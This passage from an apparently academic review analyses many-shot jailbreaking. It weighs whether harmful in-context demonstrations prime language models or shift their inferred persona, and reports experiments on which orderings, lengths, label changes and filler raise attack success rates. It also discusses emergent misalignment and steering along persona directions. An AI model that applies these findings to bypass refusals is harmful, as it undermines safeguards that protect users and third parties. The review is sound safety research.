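Multiplying $W+\Delta W$ by $v$ gives $Wv_C$, exactly what the original weights produce with the context. *Learning without training* (2025) derived this kind of update for a simple transformer layer. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extended the result to the architectures of current models such as Gemma and Llama in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*. They removed a prompt from Gemma 3, adjusted the weights to compensate, and got nearly identical output probabilities.

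This equivalence is exact, but it predicts very little. It applies even to prompts with no examples to learn from, such as one in their tests that asked for a weather forecast for Mars from an annoyed robot. The same algebra would apply whether a prompt primed the model, changed its persona or merely distracted it. The weight changes also have to be recalculated for every token, whereas real fine-tuning produces one set of weights for every input. Goldwaser and colleagues point out that infinitely many changes would reproduce the same output, so the prompt doesn't correspond to a unique fine-tuned model.

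Chen and colleagues make a stronger claim about harmful demonstrations. They say that the demonstrations move a model's activations in the same direction as real fine-tuning on those harmful answers would. Their central equation is

$$\Delta Z \approx -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta Z\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i,$$

where $Z$ is the activations for the test request, $\theta$ the weights, $\mathcal{L}_i$ the error on the $i$th harmful answer and $\eta$ the size of the training step.

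To derive the equation, they define the activations after the demonstrations as those the model would have after a small step of gradient descent, then calculate that step's effect. The derivation therefore assumes the link between reading and training that it is supposed to establish. The equation also averages over the examples, so a hundred identical examples would move the activations no further than one, unless $\eta$ grew with the number of examples. Yet the theory is meant to explain why more demonstrations have more effect. Like the simplest Bayesian formula, the average ignores the order of the examples.

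In principle, the two descriptions could still predict different learning curves. In a model with just one adjustable number, the log odds of the demonstrated answer, a step of gradient descent raises that number in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the current probability of the answer. With a step size of 1, each example adds almost 1 while the answer is rare, 0.5 when its probability is 50 per cent and 0.12 at 88 per cent. Learning slows because the model's error shrinks. In the formula from the persona experiments, by contrast, learning slows from the first example, even while the answer is rare. A real model has billions of weights, so its curve under fine-tuning could look quite different from that of the one-number model.

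A more practical test is whether demonstrations have the same side effects as fine-tuning on harmful answers, including any change in the model's answers to unrelated questions. But we would also expect unrelated answers to change if the demonstrations changed the model's intent, because a persona affects more than one kind of answer.

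## What would separate priming from changed intent

A learning curve cannot show whether harmful demonstrations prime a model or change its intent, because the same formula fits both explanations. Their predictions differ more when researchers change the demonstrations, look inside the model or ask it about something else. The table lists these predictions. In it, "weakened refusal" means that a long, unusual prompt disrupts refusal whatever the prompt contains.

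| Test | Priming | Changed intent | Weakened refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations share wording with the request | More compliance | Little difference | Little difference |
| Harmful demonstrations come late in the prompt | More compliance | More compliance if the speaker can change, otherwise no difference | Unclear |
| Benign demonstrations replace harmful ones | Less compliance, unless only layout matters | Much less compliance | No difference |
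| The model copies the demonstrated format while refusing | Rare | Possible | Possible |
| Unrelated questions follow the demonstrations | Only the form of the answers changes | The new character's traits appear | Other refusals fail too, but no new traits appear |
| Internal signs that the model recognises harm | Present | Present or absent | Present or weaker |
| Larger models | Either direction | Either direction | Either direction |

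### Tests that discriminate

The best test is to ask an unrelated question. Suppose the assistant has revealed the contents of forty parcels, and the user then asks whether it is all right to read a flatmate's diary. A primed model might answer in the clipped style of the script, but its advice should stay the same. A model that now portrays an assistant with no respect for secrets may tell the user to go ahead. Weakened refusal doesn't predict this change in advice, because the assistant would normally answer the question anyway.

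If the advice stayed the same, changed intent would still be possible, because the model might have inferred something as narrow as "answer questions about parcels". Bad advice would not settle the matter either. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it misbehave on unrelated prompts, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had models play 100 characters and answer each question in a moral questionnaire ten times per character. After fine-tuning on insecure computer code, a measure of the models' consistency fell by 75 per cent on average, compared with 60 per cent after fine-tuning on secure code. Costa and Vicente argue that harmful fine-tuning partly damages a model's ability to portray distinct characters, and perhaps also moves it towards a darker one. Harmful demonstrations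 might do the same, so researchers should check whether the supposed new character answers consistently.

Replacing harmful demonstrations with benign ones is the best test of weakened refusal, because the prompt can stay just as long. Dai and Patel set out three hypotheses for mixed prompts:

- Only the total number of demonstrations matters, because the model learns a general rule that the assistant complies.
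- Only the harmful demonstrations matter, because the model already answers harmless requests and learns nothing from seeing more of them.
- Both kinds matter. Benign demonstrations might raise compliance by making the model more cooperative, or lower it by reinforcing the usual harmless assistant.

The simplest Bayesian account predicts that only harmful demonstrations matter. A secretive assistant and an indiscreet one would both explain how to wrap a parcel, so that exchange doesn't change the odds of which one is answering. But priming can predict the same result, since safety training makes compliance with harmful requests rare, and rare structures prime more strongly. Comparing harmful with harmless demonstrations can therefore rule out an effect of length alone and the crudest form of priming, in which every compliant answer has the same effect, but it can't rule out priming altogether.

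Whether a model copies the format of the demonstrations is most informative when it refuses. Suppose every answer in the demonstrations opens with "Answer:", and the model replies, "Answer: I'd rather not spoil the surprise." The model has copied the opening without complying, so copying it is not enough to produce compliance. A refusal without the copied opening is harder to interpret, because a stock refusal might replace everything else the model would have written. Dai and Patel saw both kinds of refusal, in different models.

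Shared wording can also help separate the two explanations, because the lexical boost should make priming stronger when the request repeats words from the demonstrations. A persona should depend much less on repeated words. However, requests that share words usually share a topic too, and a model could reasonably infer that an assistant is indiscreet about parcels in particular. Researchers would therefore need paraphrases that change the words but keep the meaning.

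### Tests that fit every explanation

Any of the explanations could account for a stronger effect from late demonstrations, since priming and persona inference can both give more weight to recent turns. Even meaningless text has different effects depending on where it appears in the prompt. When Hadeliya and colleagues padded prompts with random tokens, two models' performance on harmful tasks declined faster with the padding after the task description than before it.

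Evidence that the model recognises harm does not separate priming from changed intent, because an unscrupulous character can also recognise harm. *HARC* (2026) reports that the harmfulness and refusal directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Where the two are nearly at right angles, an input can activate one without the other. A strong harm signal with a weak refusal signal would fit a primed model, an unscrupulous persona or a faulty refusal mechanism. A missing harm signal would be harder to explain as the model repeating the form of the demonstrations, but it could mean that the model had reinterpreted the request or that a long prompt had distracted it.

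Model size does not separate the two explanations either, because priming does not follow a single trend as models grow. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured contextual entrainment in seven models with 111 million to 13 billion weights. From the smallest model to the largest, the boost that a false statement gave to its wrong answer fell to about a quarter of its size, while the boost from a random word more than doubled. The effect of size on changed intent is also unclear, because larger models may be better at inferring a new persona but may also hold more firmly to the one they learned in training.

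### Why "how much" may have no single answer

Even a perfect experiment might not show what share of compliance comes from priming and what share comes from changed intent. Suppose a researcher varies whether the demonstrations repeat the same form and whether their content is harmful. The figures below are invented compliance rates for this experiment.

| | Varied form | Repeated form |
|---|---|---|
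| Harmless content | 5% | 10% |
| Harmful content | 30% | 60% |

Repeated form and harmful content together raise compliance by 55 points. Repeated form adds 5 points if it is introduced first, or 9 per cent of the rise, and 30 points if the content is already harmful, or 55 per cent. Both calculations are correct, because repeated form has little effect by itself but a large effect in combination with harmful content.

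One solution is to average over the two orders. Form then gets 17.5 of the 55 points, or 32 per cent, and content gets the other 68 per cent. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. Climate scientists face the same problem when they divide the warming in a simulation between carbon dioxide and other changes. Jansma (2026), in *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling*, proved that two methods climate scientists use always agree. One averages over every order, and the other splits each joint effect equally among the factors that produce it. In the example, form alone adds 5 points and content alone adds 25, which leaves a joint effect of 25. Form gets its own 5 points plus half of the joint effect, which is again 17.5.

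But the average is a convention for dividing credit, and it hides that nearly half of the rise occurs only when both factors are present. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) illustrates this kind of joint effect with instant coffee, which requires both powder and water. If we credit the pleasure of drinking it to whichever ingredient was added last, the credit depends on the order in which we added them.

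The result also depends on the scale. In log odds, form adds 0.75 when the content is harmless and 1.25 when it is harmful, which is 22 or 37 per cent of the total. That range is much narrower than the 9 to 55 per cent on the probability scale, because part of the apparent interaction comes from the S-shaped relationship between log odds and probability.

The shares could also differ between models or requests. The biologist Richard Lewontin made a similar point about heritability, as *Diversity and its causes* recounts. He argued that how much of a trait's variation is genetic and how much is environmental depends on which genotypes and environments the sampled population includes. Repeated form could account for a very different share with borderline requests than with requests that the model almost never answers.

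The two factors, content and form, also do not correspond neatly to changed intent and priming. Harmful content could work by priming related meanings, and repeated form could help a model recognise a consistent character. Attributing 32 per cent of the rise to form would therefore not mean that priming caused that share.

### Confounds

Harmful and benign demonstrations usually differ in more than harmfulness. A question about what is in a parcel has a different topic and wording from a question about how to wrap one, and its answer is probably shorter. Dai and Patel tried to control for this with three sets of benign requests. One came from ordinary conversations, another had harmless requests close to safety topics, and the third had harmful requests that a model had rewritten to be safe while keeping their general sentence structure. They also limited the length of each demonstration.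 These are good controls, but a rewrite has to change the words that made the request harmful, so the original demonstrations may still share more vocabulary with the harmful test requests than the rewrites do.

Researchers can mix in benign demonstrations by replacing some of the harmful ones or by adding to them. Replacing also reduces the number of harmful demonstrations, and adding also makes the prompt longer, so an experiment needs both comparisons to show whether benign demonstrations have an effect of their own.

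Scoring creates another problem, because a judge that checks for refusal does not check whether the answer is harmful. Dai and Patel's judge would probably count "it holds a lovely surprise" as compliance, although the reply reveals nothing. We would expect empty answers like this if the model copied the form of the demonstrations without becoming more willing to give away secrets.

Refusals can also be misleading. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals they saw in long prompts. They also found a few cases where an agent refused only after starting the task. Researchers therefore need to measure whether the model refuses, whether its answer is harmful, and whether it can still do harmless tasks.

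The hardest confound to remove is that priming of meaning has no clear boundary with inference of a task. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) distinguishes task recognition, in which examples help a model identify a task it already knows, from task learning, in which it picks up a new rule from them. Film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative" are enough to suggest sentiment classification, even if the labels are wrong. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) found that replacing correct labels with random ones lowered performance only slightly. This result could be described as the examples priming a familiar task or as the model inferring which task to do. Forty disclosures about parcels could likewise activate the task of disclosing secrets, and it is unclear how that would differ from inferring it.

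### One process at different levels

Priming and changed intent may be two descriptions of the same process. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the neuroscientist David Marr's framework, which has three levels. The computational level covers the problem a system solves and the ideal solution, the algorithmic level covers the steps and representations that approximate that solution, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry them out. Bayesian inference belongs to the computational level and induction heads to the implementation level, so a model could infer that the assistant is indiscreet through heads that copy from the assistant's earlier answers.

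Research on grammar gives this view some support. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, treat structural priming as in-context learning in which the task is to repeat a structure. They recorded activations while Llama models read sentences with the same verb and structure, then added those activations while the models read new sentences without a prime. Adding them in the middle and later layers shifted the models' preferences towards the recorded structure, but did not reproduce the stronger effect of surprising primes. The added activations therefore captured only part of what happens when a model reads a prime.

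Human priming can also look like inference. Xu and Zeng (2024), in *Cross-linguistic syntactic priming as rational expectation for syntactic repetition*, had 140 Chinese learners of English read sentences with a particular structure, either in clusters or spaced apart. Those who read them in clusters later showed stronger priming. Simple activation and learning accounts predict no difference, because both groups saw the structure equally often. The readers had apparently learned how likely the structure was to repeat.

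Even if this view is right, some forms of copying and inference make different predictions. Persona inference should depend on who is speaking. In *Communicative predictions can overrule linguistic priors*, people learned to expect different German word orders from two speakers. Researchers could similarly attribute the forty disclosures to the user's gossiping uncle instead of the assistant. The uncle's behaviour is poor evidence about the assistant, so persona inference predicts a much smaller effect, while copying that ignores the speaker predicts a similar one. But an attention head could include the speaker's label in the pattern it matches, so the experiment would also need questions unrelated to the disclosures.

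A model's written reasoning might provide more direct evidence. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that reasoning models rewarded for giving incorrect advice sometimes referred to a different, misaligned persona before answering. Similar references after harmful demonstrations would be evidence of changed intent, but their absence would not rule it out.

Interventions inside the model would be stronger evidence. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered models along individual directions associated with misaligned personas. Steering made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and returned misaligned models almost to normal. Researchers could suppress such directions while a model reads harmful demonstrations. If refusals returned but the model still copied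 harmless formats, that would favour changed intent. If refusals returned only when researchers switched off the attention heads that copy exact words, and the persona directions stayed active, that would favour priming.

Such experiments would have to choose the heads carefully. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, function-vector heads, which carry information about the task, also scored unusually high on tests for copying, and many had started out as induction heads earlier in training. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads while leaving the main function-vector heads intact did about as little damage as removing random heads. An experiment meant to stop copying could also remove information about the task if it didn't leave the main function-vector heads intact.

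Some evidence suggests that form and task are separable inside a model. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) measured how strongly activations grouped by task and by prompt format, on a scale where 1 means perfect grouping and 0 means none. Across all the activations, task scored 0.11 and format scored 0.13. In one small part of the activation space, the task score rose to 0.41 and the format score fell to about zero. If harmful demonstrations shifted activations in a part like this, and the shift caused compliance whatever the format, repetition of form alone would not explain the compliance.

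The interventions might also show that copying and persona inference are successive steps in one process. They would be if switching off the copying heads restored refusals and kept the persona directions inactive, and if suppressing those directions restored the same refusals while the heads still worked. Their contributions could not then be measured separately.

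## Experiments that vary the demonstrations

If a model only repeats the form of earlier answers, replacing harmful demonstrations with benign ones should make little difference. Dai and Patel tried this with four models, and it made a large difference in three of them. One of the three also copied the layout of the demonstrations almost every time, even with a mix of demonstrations that made it comply less than it did with none. Models can therefore copy form, but this isn't enough to make them comply. In experiments with much longer prompts, however, models sometimes failed to refuse even when the request was the only harmful part of the prompt.

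### Replacing harmful demonstrations with benign ones

Dai and Patel tested Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-OSS-20B, presenting the demonstrations as earlier turns in the conversation. A copy of GPT-OSS-20B with its refusals removed wrote the answers in both kinds of demonstration, so the two kinds should not differ much in style. Each model received each of the 1,404 test requests twice, with a different random selection of demonstrations each time.

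The first experiment tested the hypothesis that compliance depends only on the total number of demonstrations. It held the total at 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 and raised the harmful share from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points. Under the hypothesis, compliance would stay the same as the harmful share rose. In Llama, OLMo and Gemma, compliance generally rose with the harmful share, and the differences were statistically reliable at every total. GPT-OSS-20B rarely complied whatever the prompt contained, and its differences were small.

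The trends were the same for all three sets of benign requests. Even the safe rewrites of harmful requests, which had a similar sentence structure to the originals, did not have the same effect on Llama, OLMo or Gemma.

This counts against the crudest form of priming. It also counts against length as the main cause at these sizes, since prompts with the same number of demonstrations were roughly similar in length. It doesn't rule out priming in which rarer answers have a stronger effect.

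### Adding benign demonstrations

Dai and Patel also held the number of harmful demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32 and added benign ones. They then fitted this equation to about 42,000 responses from each model:

$$\operatorname{logit} P = \beta_0 + \beta_1\log(N_h+1) + \beta_2\log(N_b+1).$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the model complies, $\operatorname{logit} P$ is its log odds, and $N_h$ and $N_b$ are the numbers of harmful and benign demonstrations. If only harmful demonstrations matter, $\beta_2$ should be about zero. A positive $\beta_2$ means benign demonstrations raise compliance, and a negative one means they lower it.

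With natural logarithms, taking exponentials gives odds of complying proportional to $(N_h+1)^{\beta_1}(N_b+1)^{\beta_2}$. Adding 31 benign demonstrations to a prompt that had none therefore multiplies the odds by $32^{\beta_2}$.

| Model | $\beta_2$ | Odds of complying after adding 31 benign demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | 0.50 times as high |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | 0.54 times as high |
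| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 (not significant) | 0.96 times as high |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | 1.12 times as high |

For example, if Gemma complied with 60 per cent of requests before, its odds of complying would fall from 1.5 to 0.75 and its compliance rate to 43 per cent. Most of the effect comes from the first few benign demonstrations. According to the equation, halving the odds again would take another 992 demonstrations.

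For OLMo, the reported p-value implies that the effect of 31 benign demonstrations on the odds of compliance is between a 9 per cent fall and a 1 per cent rise. This is close enough to zero to support the hypothesis that only harmful demonstrations matter, at least for this model. The increase for GPT-OSS-20B is statistically significant but small, about one percentage point at a compliance rate of 10 per cent. Dai and Patel guess that the model's developers trained it to resist long runs of harmful demonstrations but not mixtures of harmful and benign ones.

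The falls in harmful compliance in Llama and Gemma are harder to explain. If longer prompts weaken refusal, adding demonstrations should raise compliance. The simplest form of priming also predicts a rise, because the demonstrations add compliant answers to the prompt. The simplest Bayesian account predicts no change, because it assumes benign demonstrations are uninformative.

Dai and Patel suggest that benign demonstrations reinforce the persona of a helpful and harmless assistant. This would work only if the persona suggested by harmful demonstrations answered even harmless requests differently from the assistant. If that persona is spiteful, thirty patient explanations of how to tie a ribbon are evidence against it.

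Averaging could also produce the fall. Anil and colleagues describe a simplified model in which one attention head spreads its attention evenly over the demonstrations and averages what it reads from them. Benign demonstrations would pull that average towards ordinary behaviour. This would happen whether the head carried information about the form of the answers or about the character giving them, so the effect fits both priming and changed intent.

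### The effect of preference optimisation

OLMo's developers have released versions of the model from different stages of its training, so Dai and Patel could see when its response to benign demonstrations changed. The first version had been through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The second had also been through direct preference optimisation, and the final version had then been through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

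After supervised fine-tuning alone, $\beta_2$ was +0.092, so 31 benign demonstrations would raise the odds of complying with a harmful request by more than a third. After preference optimisation it was −0.011, which is not reliably different from zero. The last stage barely changed $\beta_2$, though it lowered compliance overall.

Helpful answers of any kind made the early version of OLMo more likely to answer a harmful request, much as priming predicts. Dai and Patel think its refusals were still entangled with its general cooperativeness. The same effect could also arise if the model inferred from the benign demonstrations the persona of an assistant that does whatever it is told.

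Preference optimisation might remove the effect because it contrasts a good answer with a bad one to the same request. Training on such pairs could make a model base its decision more on the request itself and less on how agreeable the conversation has been. But the experiment covers only one family of models, and the training data changed along with the method, so it can't show which change was responsible. It does show that priming measured at one stage of training may be a poor guide to priming in the same model at the next stage.

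### The order of the demonstrations

In those experiments the benign demonstrations always came before the harmful ones. Dai and Patel also tried prompts of 64 demonstrations, half of them harmful, in five arrangements. The harmful ones came at the start, in the middle or at the end, alternated with the benign ones, or were scattered at random.

Compliance was highest when the harmful demonstrations came last. Moving them from the start to the end raised compliance by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo, but hardly changed it in GPT-OSS-20B. Alternating and random orders produced compliance rates in between.

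A preference for recent examples fits both explanations. However, compliance was nearly the same whether 16 benign demonstrations followed the harmful ones, as in the middle arrangement, or 32 did, as when the harmful ones came first. If a demonstration's influence faded steadily with distance, the middle arrangement should have produced more compliance. Either the influence fades almost completely within 16 exchanges, or a run of ordinary behaviour at the end makes the model treat the assistant as its usual self again.

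Fast fading cannot be the whole explanation, though. In the experiments that added benign demonstrations, these came at the start of the prompt, and the harmful ones stayed right next to the test request. The benign demonstrations still roughly halved the odds of compliance in Gemma and Llama, so early exchanges can have a large effect even when up to 32 harmful ones follow them.

The effect of order also depends on the mix. With 16 harmful and 48 benign demonstrations, Gemma complied with 51.1 per cent of requests when the harmful ones came last and 22 to 32 per cent in the other orders. Its rate with no demonstrations was 22.4 per cent, so in the least effective order the 16 harmful examples made almost no difference. With 48 harmful and 16 benign demonstrations, alternating them led to slightly more compliance than putting all the harmful ones last (72.5 per cent against 68.3). The alternating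 prompt also ended with a run of harmful demonstrations, because the benign ones ran out after 16 pairs.

These experiments do not isolate the effect of the last exchange. With equal numbers of harmful and benign demonstrations, the alternating order ended with a single benign one, but it also spread the harmful ones throughout the prompt. The last exchange may have a large effect, since Chen and colleagues found that a single safe demonstration placed last substantially lowered the attack success rate.

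### Copying the format

To compare copying with compliance, Dai and Patel began every answer in the demonstrations with the same words, a neutral "Answer:" in one version and a cheerful offer to help in another. They then counted how often the model's reply to a harmful request began the same way.

With equal numbers of harmful and benign demonstrations, Llama used the neutral opening in 86.9 per cent of its refusals and the cheerful one in 51.5 per cent, so it could open as if it were about to answer and then decline. Gemma used the cheerful opening in 52.1 per cent of its compliant replies but only 0.1 per cent of its refusals, and it almost never refused with the neutral opening. OLMo fell between the two, using the cheerful opening in roughly 15 to 18 per cent of its refusals. GPT-OSS-20B gave a standard refusal that ignored the demonstrated format.

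Changing the mix of demonstrations given to Llama produced the most striking result. The compliance figures below come from prompts without a fixed opening, because such an opening could itself affect compliance.

| Harmful demonstrations out of 64 | Change in Llama's compliance compared with no demonstrations |
|---|---|
| 16 | −10.5 points |
| 32 | +7.0 points |
| 48 | +17.0 points |

Llama copied the neutral opening of the demonstrated answers between 86 and 92 per cent of the time in all three mixes. With 16 harmful demonstrations, the prompt contained 64 compliant answers, but Llama complied less often than with no demonstrations. When Dai and Patel put the same mix in random order, it complied 15.8 per cent of the time, compared with 33.8 per cent with no demonstrations.

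Llama copied the neutral opening without complying, and Gemma did roughly the reverse. Gemma's compliance rose by about 30 points or more in every mix with the harmful demonstrations last, but it used the neutral opening in less than 3 per cent of all its replies. Copying the demonstrations' opening words therefore does not explain why Gemma complied.

This evidence is stronger against priming of exact wording, the kind of repetition that attention heads produce when they copy single tokens, than against priming of a more abstract pattern, such as "a request followed by an answer". People reuse a sentence structure without reusing its words, and a model could similarly repeat compliance without repeating the wording. But 64 answers made Llama refuse more, and an abstract pattern could explain this only if it distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Such a pattern is close to the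 inferred task "answer harmful requests", so priming of this kind differs little from a mild change of intent.

Gemma's refusals are less informative. Dai and Patel think the refusals override everything the model has picked up from the demonstrations, which would hide any priming.

Some evidence suggests that form contributes. When the demonstrations began with the cheerful offer instead of no fixed opening, compliance rose by 9 to 16 points in Llama and OLMo. The requests were of the same kind, so the added words must have caused the rise. In Llama the increase was about as large as the difference between 32 and 48 harmful demonstrations. But an eager opening is also evidence about the assistant's character, so either mechanism could explain the rise. In Gemma the same words lowered compliance by 19 to 23 points. Dai and Patel suggest that the words may have made the model more cautious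 or disrupted its usual wording of compliant answers.

### Harmless and meaningless filler

Kim and colleagues concluded instead that the length of the prompt matters most and its content hardly matters. They tested three Llama models and three Qwen2.5 models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They used 50 test requests that models had refused when the prompt contained no examples. They repeated each experiment five times, with the examples in a different order each time.

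One comparison used prompts that began with an ordinary instruction to be a helpful chatbot, followed by harmful demonstrations of about 250 tokens each. With 256 demonstrations, or about 64,000 tokens, no model had an attack success rate above 10 per cent. With 512, which filled the 128,000-token context, the rate rose to 92 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and 78 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B. It was 22 per cent for Qwen2.5-14B, 4 per cent for Qwen2.5-72B and zero for the two smaller Llama models.

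To separate the effect of prompt length from that of the number of demonstrations, Kim and colleagues also varied the length of each demonstration. In this and the later experiments, the prompt began with an instruction that gave the model a role in which its usual rules did not apply. For Qwen2.5-7B, attacks with 512 demonstrations succeeded 87 per cent of the time when the demonstrations filled 128,000 tokens, but only 2 per cent when they were short enough to fit in about 32,000. At 128,000 tokens, the success rate was also high with 128 long demonstrations (92 per cent) and with 2,048 short ones (64 per cent). This is good evidence that prompt length affects the success rate for this model.

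The results for Llama-3.1-70B were much less regular. Prompts with 128 demonstrations succeeded 68 per cent of the time at about 8,000 tokens, 4 per cent at about 32,000 and 88 per cent at about 128,000. Length makes a difference here too, but longer prompts are not always more effective.

Kim and colleagues then replaced the harmful demonstrations with harmless exchanges or exchanges in meaningless pseudo-Latin. The table gives the attack success rates for Llama-3.1-70B as percentages.

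| Content of the examples | 0 examples | 1 | 8 | 64 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.1 | 46.9 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 84.8 |
| Harmless | 3.0 | 83.0 | 89.5 | 33.0 | 0.0 | 33.1 |
| Meaningless | 2.5 | 4.5 | 60.5 | 14.0 | 0.0 | 76.0 |

A single harmless exchange raised the rate from 3 to 83 per cent, and 256 exchanges lowered it to zero. Neither priming nor persona inference predicts this rise and fall, since the effect of each should grow or level off as examples accumulate. Essays had a similar effect, with a rate of 91 per cent at about 8,000 tokens and 15 per cent at 128,000. Essays contain no assistant turns, so they give the model no compliant answer to repeat and no evidence about the assistant's character.

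Repeating a single exchange tests the effect of repetition alone, because the later copies add nothing new. In Llama-3.1-8B, one harmless exchange raised the attack success rate from 2 to 26 per cent. The rate stayed at about 35 per cent between 2 and 32 copies, and was below 1 per cent by 512 copies. In Gemini 1.5 Pro, 512 different harmful demonstrations produced a rate of 31 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for 512 copies of one harmful exchange. The two prompts were similar in length, so length cannot explain the gap, and exact repetition should have given the copies the higher rate.

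### Reconciling the two studies

The studies disagree partly because they tested different things. Kim and colleagues tried their harmless and meaningless examples only together with the instruction to drop the usual rules. Their results therefore show that such examples can help the instruction work, but not that the examples alone make a model comply. Dai and Patel used no such instruction.

The prompts also differed in length. In the experiments that varied the share of harmful demonstrations, Dai and Patel cut each demonstration to 2,000 characters and used at most 128, so the demonstrations took up no more than about 64,000 tokens of English. With an ordinary instruction, the sharp rise that Kim and colleagues saw came only beyond that length, as the prompt approached the longest input the models support. A model's training might have less effect near that limit for reasons unrelated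 to the demonstrations.

The scoring may exaggerate the breakdown, because the judge might have counted garbled replies to very long prompts as successes. Kim and colleagues told the judge that the requests were almost always harmful and asked it to decide mainly whether the model had accepted or rejected them, and a garbled reply is not a rejection. The judge's verdicts matched known labels 96 per cent of the time on a separate set of answers.

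Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, but their results differed. In Dai and Patel's mixed prompts, harmful demonstrations raised its compliance by up to 17 points. In Kim and colleagues' tests with an ordinary instruction, it answered none of the 50 requests, however many harmful demonstrations the prompt contained. The choice of requests probably explains much of this difference. Kim and colleagues removed every request that models would answer without demonstrations, while Dai and Patel kept a broad set, about a third of which Llama answered without any. Demonstrations may shift a model's decision on borderline requests and have no visible effect on clearly harmful ones.

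The format may also matter. Dai and Patel gave the demonstrations as separate turns of a real conversation. Kim and colleagues wrote them into one block of text with speaker labels, which a model might treat as a document about another assistant.

Harmless examples worked better than harmful ones in the Llama models, which remains puzzling because Dai and Patel found that benign demonstrations made Llama refuse more. Safety training may be the reason. Kim and colleagues note that Llama 3.1's developers reported training it to resist many-shot jailbreaking. A model trained this way could recognise a run of harmful demonstrations as an attack, especially after an instruction to ignore its rules, and be less likely to refuse when harmless questions follow the same instruction. Results from Llama-3.1-8B fit this idea, since harmful examples affected the model more than harmless ones before instruction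 tuning, and tuning reversed the order.

Dai and Patel provide the better evidence on why models follow harmful demonstrations, because they used far more requests, left out the competing instruction and compared both kinds of demonstration in otherwise similar prompts. Kim and colleagues do show that a model can fail to refuse even when the prompt contains nothing harmful to imitate. A high attack success rate when the prompt nearly fills the context window is therefore weak evidence for either priming or changed intent, unless the researchers also tested filler of the same length. The missing experiment would compare harmful demonstrations with harmless and meaningless ones at lengths up to the full context window, using real conversation turns and an ordinary instruction.

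### Changing the labels, language or topic

Earlier experiments by Anil and colleagues in 2024 changed a different feature of the demonstrations, the labels that mark who is speaking. They swapped the user's and assistant's labels, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". All the changes shifted the starting level of the curve but left its slope much the same, so the model learned from the demonstrations at about the same rate. If anything, the unfamiliar labels made the demonstrations more effective, perhaps by making them look less like the conversations used in safety training.

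The model evidently did not depend on the exact labels it had seen in training. To find out why, the team compared the model's activations at the user's and assistant's labels in 1,000 ordinary conversations and found a direction that separated the two roles. They then replaced the labels with unrelated words, such as fruit names. Over the first few exchanges, the activations at each new label moved towards those of the role it stood for. This happened even when the assistant spoke first, which is unusual in training.

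A model can therefore work out from the conversation who is playing the assistant, as persona inference requires. This doesn't show that the model infers anything about the assistant's character. The finding also affects the proposed experiment in which a gossiping uncle reveals what is in the parcels. If the uncle takes the assistant's place in each exchange, the model may come to represent him as the assistant, so the prompt would need to show the real assistant alongside him.

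The label experiments also did not involve refusals. In their demonstrations, the assistant answered harmless questions with insults, and Claude 2.0 picked up this behaviour much more easily than answering harmful requests. After about eight demonstrations, more than half of its replies were insulting, whereas after eight demonstrations of answering harmful requests, it gave harmful answers to no more than 1.2 per cent of the requests in any category.

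*Compromesso! Italian Many-Shot Jailbreaks Undermine the Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) changed the language of the whole exchange instead of just the labels. Italian demonstrations made every tested model more likely to give unsafe answers, so the effect is not limited to English. More demonstrations generally had a larger effect, though with diminishing returns, and one small model, Gemma 2B, became safer again at 32 demonstrations. To find out whether the effect depends on repeated words, researchers would have to give the demonstrations in one language and the request in another.

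Anil and colleagues came closer to testing this when they changed the topic of the demonstrations. For requests about deception, demonstrations about discrimination alone did not work, but demonstrations from a range of other topics worked about as well as demonstrations about deception. In most of the other categories, a mismatch in topic weakened the effect, but compliance still rose with the number of demonstrations.

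Persona inference explains this pattern. An assistant that reveals only what is in parcels may be indiscreet only about parcels, but one that also reads out diaries and repeats private phone calls probably doesn't respect secrets in general. Priming can explain the pattern too, because a varied set of demonstrations is more likely to include one that is close to the test request in words or meaning. Researchers could separate the two explanations by choosing varied demonstrations that are no closer to the request than the narrow ones.

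Kim and colleagues did not find the same benefit from variety. The topic of the demonstrations made little consistent difference, and single-topic prompts often did as well as mixed ones. They suggest that the two papers' results may differ because of where the demonstrations came from. Kim and colleagues took most of theirs from public datasets, whereas Anil and colleagues generated new ones with a model that had not been trained to refuse.

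### Larger and smaller models

In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models needed fewer harmful demonstrations because they learned faster from each one, which appears as a steeper slope in the scaling laws. For an older family of models with up to 52 billion weights, however, Anil and colleagues found that a formula in which size had no effect on the speed of learning fit the results on factual questions and school mathematics, but not those on questions about psychopathy.

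The results from Kim and colleagues show no steady trend with model size either. With 512 harmful demonstrations and an ordinary instruction, the attack success rate for the Qwen2.5 models was 92 per cent at 7 billion parameters, 22 per cent at 14 billion and 4 per cent at 72 billion. For the Llama models, it was zero at 3 and 8 billion parameters and 78 per cent at 70 billion.

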